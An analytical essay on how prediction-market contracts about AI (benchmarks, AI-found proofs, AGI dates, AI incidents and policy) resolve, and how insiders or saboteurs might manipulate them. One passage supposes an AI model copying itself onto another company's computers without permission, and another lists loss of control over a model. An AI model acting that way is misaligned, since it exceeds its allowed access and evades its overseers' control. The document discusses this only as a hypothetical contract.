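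Kalshi's rule for a leader's death, which pays the last traded price, would work better here. If the exchange did the same when a test is retired, the contract would be worth 0.42 / (1 − 0.30), or 60 cents, which is the probability the reader wants. This assumes that nobody sees the retirement coming and that it is unrelated to the scores. In practice, organisations often retire a test because models have nearly mastered it. A default of No is then even worse, because the models' success on the test leads to the contract paying nothing.

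The argument for a named test version, a waiting period and a payout at the earlier market price is strong, though it rests on arithmetic rather than data from benchmark markets. Basing the payout on an average of prices over several days would be safer than using the last trade. Position limits matter less here than in markets on release dates, except for staff who run the tests or see scores before publication. Closing trading on the day developers first receive the results would keep most of these people out, if the testers were willing to announce that date.

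### Mathematical proofs

Even when an AI achievement is a proof, which anyone can check, the choice of judge decides when a contract on it pays. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

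The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, but its rules require publication in a suitable journal or similar outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Three contracts on the same proof could therefore pay out years apart.

| What the contract names as its source | Earliest that the proof could count |
|---|---|
| The Lean community's certificate | 21 November 2026 |
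| Publication in a journal | After peer review, which for a proof this important could take a year or more |
| The award of the Clay prize | Two years after publication, so not before late 2028 |

If all three contracts had a deadline at the end of 2027, the Lean version would pay, the journal version might, and the Clay version certainly would not, although the proof is correct in all three cases. Waiting also lowers the price. Even if everyone were certain that Clay would pay the prize in four years, a trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay only 85.5 cents for a contract that pays $1 at that time.

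Before computer checking, an exchange had some reason to wait for mathematicians, because famous problems attract many false proofs. A Lean certificate removes most of that reason. The exchange still has to confirm that the computer checked the right statement, but that is a much smaller job than reading 17 million lines.

What counted as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem depended on how the problem was worded. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions or can "blow up", producing infinite speeds. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, that the equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Clay's official statement of the problem allows such a force, so this was a solution. Many people would have assumed that the problem was about a fluid with no outside force. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge settled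 that version on 20 November, as Terence Tao describes in a November 2026 post on the unforced results. A contract on "the Clay problem" would have paid out ten weeks before one on "blow-up without an outside force".

Questions about who did the work are harder to settle. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work, according to *Live Science* (September 2026). If a contract covered which company's AI would solve the problem first, the exchange's staff or UMA's voters would have to judge that dispute. A contract on whether an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis has a similar weakness, since Alpöge guided the approach until close to the end. A contract on whether a computer-checked proof exists would avoid both disputes, but it would no longer be about AI.

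There is a strong case for settling markets about mathematical proofs on a computer check of the stated theorem. An exchange should cancel standing orders when somebody publishes a proof, then let trading continue. In the Riemann case, the price could have served as a forecast of the check for only a day. Exchanges have to rely more on position limits to guard against insiders, because nobody can schedule a trading close before a discovery. OpenAI's agents needed less than four days, and everyone watching them knew they were making progress.

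### Contracts on AGI by a distant date

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. A contract on whether AGI will arrive by a date four years away clearly shows the problem of waiting for resolution, because traders' money is tied up until then. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, a contract on an event that will never happen can trade at up to 14.5 cents, and a price of 30 cents is compatible with any probability from 18% to 35%.

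People who follow AI closely may need a higher return than that, particularly if they hold shares in technology companies and expect them to rise. Somebody who expects to earn 10% a year elsewhere has no financial reason to bet against an impossible event four years away if it is priced at 31.7 cents. These people are therefore unlikely to correct an inflated price.

Interest on open positions removes most of this error for traders who could earn 4% elsewhere. At Kalshi's 3.5%, if the price stays steady, the most a contract on an impossible event can trade for before betting against it becomes worthwhile falls from 14.5 cents to 2.1 cents, and a price of 30 cents would imply a probability between 28% and 31%. Interest is the best-supported remedy for distant questions, since Maresca's simulated traders made smaller errors when they earned it. A low cap on stakes would reduce accuracy, because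 a sceptic has to put up 70 cents or more per contract and wait four years for the payout.

Paying traders interest doesn't fix a vague definition, which causes the same trouble as the word "permanent" did in the Iran contracts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that by 2030 a system exists that everyone accepts as AGI, and a 50% chance of one that only some experts accept and that the judges would count 30% of the time. A contract on AGI by 2030 would then be worth 25 cents, 15 of which would depend on the judges. An exchange could instead list a set of specific achievements, each with its own resolution source, though any single test may be obsolete before the deadline.

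Forecasters on Metaculus stake no money, so a long wait for resolution doesn't tie up their funds and can't keep their estimates too high. They also lose no money by being careless. If Metaculus gave AGI a 20% chance while a contract that paid no interest traded at 30 cents, the two would not necessarily disagree, because the wait could keep the price that far above traders' own estimates.

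## Markets on AI incidents and AI policy

Companies announce their own model launches and test scores, but a company whose AI system has caused harm may keep quiet for months or not know that the system was at fault. A contract on an AI incident therefore depends on what somebody finds and publishes as well as on what happened.

### Rare events that come to light late

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an AI system causes a disaster of some stated size, and that such disasters take six months to become public. A one-year contract that pays $1 if such a disaster both happens and becomes public by 31 December in effect covers only January to June. It is worth about 5 cents, which implies half the actual annual probability of a disaster.

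The exchange could instead count any disaster up to 31 December and wait until the following June for reports. This would tie up traders' money for longer. If they can earn 4% a year elsewhere, the highest price at which sceptics would not bet against an event with a 10% chance rises from 13.5 to 15.1 cents. The wait could therefore add 1.6 cents of error, but it would remove a larger error of five cents.

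Some AI incidents never become public. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an incident is disclosed, and the chance of an incident is 10%. If outsiders ever learn of only 40% of incidents, the contract is worth 4 cents, no matter how long the exchange waits to resolve it. A law that raised that share to 80% would double the price, even though AI had become no more dangerous.

When events are rare, readers also have almost no way to check the market's record. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance at 2%, another puts it at 4%, and the first is right, it would take about 470 independent one-year contracts, on average, for the evidence to favour the first by 20 to 1. Readers have to judge these prices by how other cheap contracts have done, and on Kalshi those have been overpriced.

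### Deciding whether AI was the cause

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, systems failed at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026) that a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

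However, the NSA's outage was indirectly connected to AI. AI now finds many software flaws, organisations are rushing to patch them, and a hurried patch can break something else. The US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to this kind of patching.

A contract on whether "AI causes a major outage" in November could have gone either way, depending on its test for a cause.

| Test in the contract | Microsoft 365 | NSA |
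|---|---|---|
| An AI system malfunctioned | No, on Microsoft's account | No, since the AI found real flaws, as intended |
| The outage would not have happened without AI | No, on Microsoft's account | Probably yes |
| The operator or a senior official names AI as a cause | No | Arguable, since the official named the patching |

The second test will become less useful as programmers use AI for more of their code, because more ordinary failures will meet it. The third is easy to check, but it rewards traders for predicting what people will admit. A company that sells AI would rather blame a network fault, while its customer might prefer to blame the AI.

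An official investigation provides better evidence for resolving a market. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes a probable cause for the accidents it investigates, usually after one to two years. An exchange could use its findings to resolve a market on a driverless car crash, but traders would bear the full cost of the long wait. Few other kinds of AI incident have a similar investigator.

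### Records that could settle a contract

The candidate sources differ in what they make public as well as in their speed.

| Source | What outsiders can see | How late |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, a volunteer project | Entries that link to news reports; the public submits them and editors check them | After press coverage, sometimes by years |
| The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Events that software picks out of news articles | Soon after press coverage |
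| California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models | A yearly anonymised summary, starting in 2027 | Up to a year or more after the developer's report |
| EU AI Act | No routine publication of individual reports | Not applicable |

The two laws require fast reports to officials rather than to the public. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The EU Act gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident in most cases, ten if someone has died, and two if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted.

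Suppose an incident happens in March 2027 and the developer discovers it in June. The state would know within 15 days of the discovery, and the public might read about it in the summary for 2028, without the company's name. The summary could settle a contract on how many incidents California recorded, but not one on whether a particular company had an incident. Meanwhile, staff at the office and the developer would know part of the answer for months, which is a strong case for a low cap on winnings.

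SB 53 also covers only a short list of severe cases, such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. The list does not include outages caused by hurried patching. The EU definition is wider because it includes harm that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", and providers must report once they see a reasonable likelihood of a causal link. An exchange could use that wording, but its staff or UMA's voters would have to apply it without the official reports.

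The press-based databases are public, so an exchange can use them now. Their counts reflect press attention as well as harm, and anyone can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database. A trader who holds Yes on "at least 300 new entries this year" could submit ten real but forgotten incidents from earlier years. This would be an easy and arguably honest way to manipulate the outcome. The exchange could prevent most of this by counting only incidents that happened during the contract's period and were reported in the press before a stated date.

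### What a saboteur could earn

A contract that pays when something goes wrong gives its holders an incentive to make it go wrong. That incentive grows with the number of contracts they can buy before the price rises.

Suppose Yes on an AI disaster costs 5 cents, and a fixed number of contracts is on offer at each further cent. A saboteur who is certain of success buys until the position limit binds or the price reaches $1. The profits are:

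| Contracts on offer per cent of price | $850 limit | $3,500 limit | $125,000 limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,800 | $4,400 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| 1,000 | $8,100 | $18,400 | $45,100 | $45,100 |
| 10,000 | $14,000 | $44,000 | $327,500 | $451,300 |

The inflation contract in the first section had about 100 contracts on offer at its best price and about 10,000 one cent higher, so this range is realistic for Kalshi. The figures would rise if unsuspecting sellers kept refilling the order book, and fall quickly if the saboteur might fail. With a 50% chance of success, no position limit and the deepest book, the saboteur would stop buying at 50 cents and expect a profit of about $101,000, not accounting for the risk of prison.

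People who can do serious damage to computer systems have better ways to make money from it than betting on event contracts. Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, paid hackers about $4.4 million in 2021, and the health insurer UnitedHealth paid $22 million in 2024. Someone who could knock 5% off a large company's share price could match the biggest profit in the table by betting about $9 million against the shares. Other saboteurs have political motives or a grudge, and a few thousand dollars would add little to their motivation. Profit from event contracts is therefore usually a minor motive for serious harm.

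Manipulation is a greater concern when the act that decides a contract is easy to carry out and to pass off as a mistake. PYMNTS's *CFTC Proposes New Rules For What’s Allowed on Prediction Markets* (2026) describes how Major League Baseball suspended a pitcher over wagers that two of a teammate's pitches would be balls. Both pitches went far outside the strike zone. The AI equivalent would be an engineer who leaves a known fault alone until after a deadline, or a tester who provokes a chatbot into saying something outrageous. Even the $14,000 in the table might be enough to tempt someone to do this.

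An exchange could keep traders from profiting by deliberately causing an AI incident if it adapted Kalshi's rule for a leader's death and paid the earlier market price in such cases. Someone would then have to establish intent, which may take longer than finding the cause.

### The public-interest review

US law lets the CFTC bar event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or activity that is unlawful under federal or state law. In 2024 the agency proposed to ban all such contracts. Gayed (2026) reports in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* that the agency withdrew that plan in February 2026. The rule it approved on 4 December replaces the ban with a review of individual contracts. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

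The rule covers a contract only if its settlement depends on an event within one of the five activities. The CFTC then weighs the contract's value for hedging and forecasting against the risks of manipulation, unclear settlement and misuse of confidential information. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the agency expects contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war to fail this review in the "overwhelming majority" of cases.

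The June proposal, CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), shows how the agency would sort particular questions. The final rule keeps its settlement test, though individual examples may have changed. Applied to AI incidents, the proposal's reasoning gives roughly these results:

| Question | Likely treatment | Closest example in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A state-backed group uses AI to shut down a foreign power grid for a day | Terrorism | A cyberattack that stops electricity transmission for over 24 hours |
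| A foreign army's AI-guided drone strikes a named city | War | A missile or drone strike on a city |
| Someone uses a cloned voice to steal $10 million | Unlawful act | A murder |
| A court convicts someone of that theft | Outside the rule | A conviction for securities fraud |
| US losses from AI-enabled fraud pass a stated total in 2027 | Unlawful activity, but likely to pass | Crime rates over a wide area and a long period |
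| A named foreign data centre goes offline by June | War, unless the terms exclude an attack | A foreign facility that stops working |

The last row matters most for AI. Under the proposal, a neutral question counts as involving terrorism, war or assassination if any of these could cause a Yes, unless the contract's terms rule that out. An exchange that wants to list a contract on AI-related outages may therefore have to exclude attacks. Resolving the contract would then require determining whether an attack caused the outage, as well as whether AI did, and the answer may not be clear for days. The price would also leave out some of the risk that readers care about.

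The proposal is harder to apply to acts by an AI system itself. A person who copied software onto another company's computers without permission would probably be breaking the law. But the proposal's examples of unlawful acts concern people, so it isn't clear whether a contract on a model copying itself this way would face review. If it did, one factor against it under the proposal would be that the few people with real insight would be staff whose duties prevent them from trading.

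The CFTC also worries that attackers could buy No contracts to make a planned attack look unlikely. With 10,000 contracts on offer at each cent, moving Yes from 5 to 2 cents would cost about $29,000, all of which the attacker would lose if the attack succeeded. An organised group could afford that. But this would work only if the authorities would act at 5 cents but not at 2, which seems unlikely.

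The 90-day review must begin within ten days of listing. The exchange receives the CFTC's written concerns by day 15 and may respond by day 30. If the CFTC issues no order by the end of the review, the contract may stay listed. Shaw (2026) argues in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, a critique of the proposal, that this turns a failure to review a contract into approval by default, which a later Commission would find hard to reverse.

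The timetable is also long for short contracts, since one listed on 1 March about an event in April would settle before the deadline for an order. The proposal lets the agency ask an exchange to suspend trading during a review, and that request may be the only part of the process that affects short contracts.

### Bills, orders and agreements

Most AI policy questions fall outside the review because the proposal generally excludes legislative votes, the enactment of laws and political appointments. It cites contracts on whether a bill becomes law as a way for businesses to hedge a risk they otherwise couldn't. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, had asked the CFTC to go further and treat betting on elections and pending geopolitical events as contrary to the public interest, partly because officials can abuse inside information.

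A contract on a bill has to specify the provision as well as the bill. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate removed that section by 99 votes to 1, and three days later the bill became law without it. A contract on the bill would have resolved to Yes even though the ban had failed. Congress also often passes a small bill's text inside a larger one, in which case a contract that names only the small bill's number would resolve to No although its text had become law.

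Congress enacts only one or two of every hundred bills, so contracts on AI bills are mostly long shots that take a long time to resolve. Suppose a bill has a 1% chance of passing within a two-year Congress. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, sceptics have no reason to push the contract's price below 8.5 cents. Low-priced political contracts on Kalshi have also been overpriced long before closing, though that finding applies to AI bills only by analogy.

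Contracts on executive orders have a different weakness, because one person signs the orders and the aides who draft them may know the date weeks ahead. Suppose a contract on an order being signed by 30 June trades at 60 cents, and an aide buys No at 40. Delaying the signing from 30 June to 1 July would win the bet without changing the policy. An aide who bet the full amount allowed under a $3,500 limit would make a profit of $5,250. An exchange can make this harder by choosing deadlines weeks away from any likely signing.

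International agreements may not produce a document. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

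| Wording of a contract on military AI | Evidence after the talks | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments publish a text with the commitment | Neither did | No |
| A senior official of either government says the leaders agreed to it | Bessent did | Yes |
| Credible news reports confirm an agreement | A headline reports one, and the article notes that no written statement contains it | Dispute |

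China's phrase covers all AI and doesn't mention military decisions, which makes the problem with loosely worded contracts worse. An exchange could list the first two versions side by side, and the gap between their prices would show how likely traders thought it was that officials would claim an agreement without writing it down. The first version better indicates whether a commitment will last, but even a published statement is far short of a treaty in force.

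### Officials who trade, and votes in progress

The best evidence on trading by government insiders comes from military contracts, such as those on Iran and on Nicolás Maduro's removal. AI policy contracts probably attract less money, but more people have advance knowledge. Party leaders and their staff know roughly how a vote will go before it starts.

New rules may make these traders easier to find. Kalshi plans to make some users disclose their employer, according to PYMNTS. The CFTC will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities under new reporting rules that apply from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Neither measure would expose a staff member who passes a tip to a friend.

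For a scheduled vote, an exchange could cancel standing orders when voting starts and leave trading open. The football evidence suggests that prices adjust quickly once everybody can see the news, and a roll call is public as it happens. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a legislator who holds contracts could trade during the count and then cast the deciding vote. Closing trading when the vote begins would prevent that, and people who follow the prices would lose little because the result is known within the hour.

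The price from the day before a scheduled vote can serve as the forecast. Nobody outside the White House knows when an executive order will come, so a cap on winnings is the more practical safeguard in markets on these orders.

### When policymakers act on the price

Traders can gain from manipulating a price only if decision-makers use it. Manipulation is then profitable if the value of the decision to the trader, multiplied by the resulting change in its probability, exceeds the expected loss on the trades.

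Suppose a legislative committee has announced that it will take up a licensing bill for AI developers if a contract on a major AI incident rises above 20 cents. The contract trades at 12 cents, which matches the true probability of an incident, and 1,000 contracts are on offer at each cent above that. A supporter of the bill can lift the price to 21 cents by buying 9,000 contracts for about $1,500, at an expected loss of about $400. In a market ten times as deep, the expected loss is about $4,000. If the bill is worth $10 million to the buyer and the higher price raises the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point, the expected gain is $100,000.

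Other traders can counter the buyer by selling, if position limits allow it. Every 10,000 contracts they sell to the buyer at 21 cents cost the buyer another $900 on average.

A position limit like PredictIt's $3,500 would not stop the push in the thinner market, which takes only $1,500. In the deeper market, the purchase would have to be split among five people. A limit does more to hinder someone who wants to make an incident look less likely. Pushing the deeper market down from a correct price of 21 cents to 12 means buying 90,000 No contracts for about $75,000, which would take 22 people at the same limit. A low limit could therefore make it easier to exaggerate a danger than to play it down.

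The committee can do more than the exchange. With a fixed trigger, a small push in the price can cause a large change in policy, so officials would do better to treat the price as one piece of evidence. If they want a trigger, they could use a monthly average and require the trigger to be met on several exchanges. A monthly average may still offer little protection in a thin market, since the pushes on Manifold lasted longer than a month. Officials should therefore check how much it would cost to move the price before giving it any weight.
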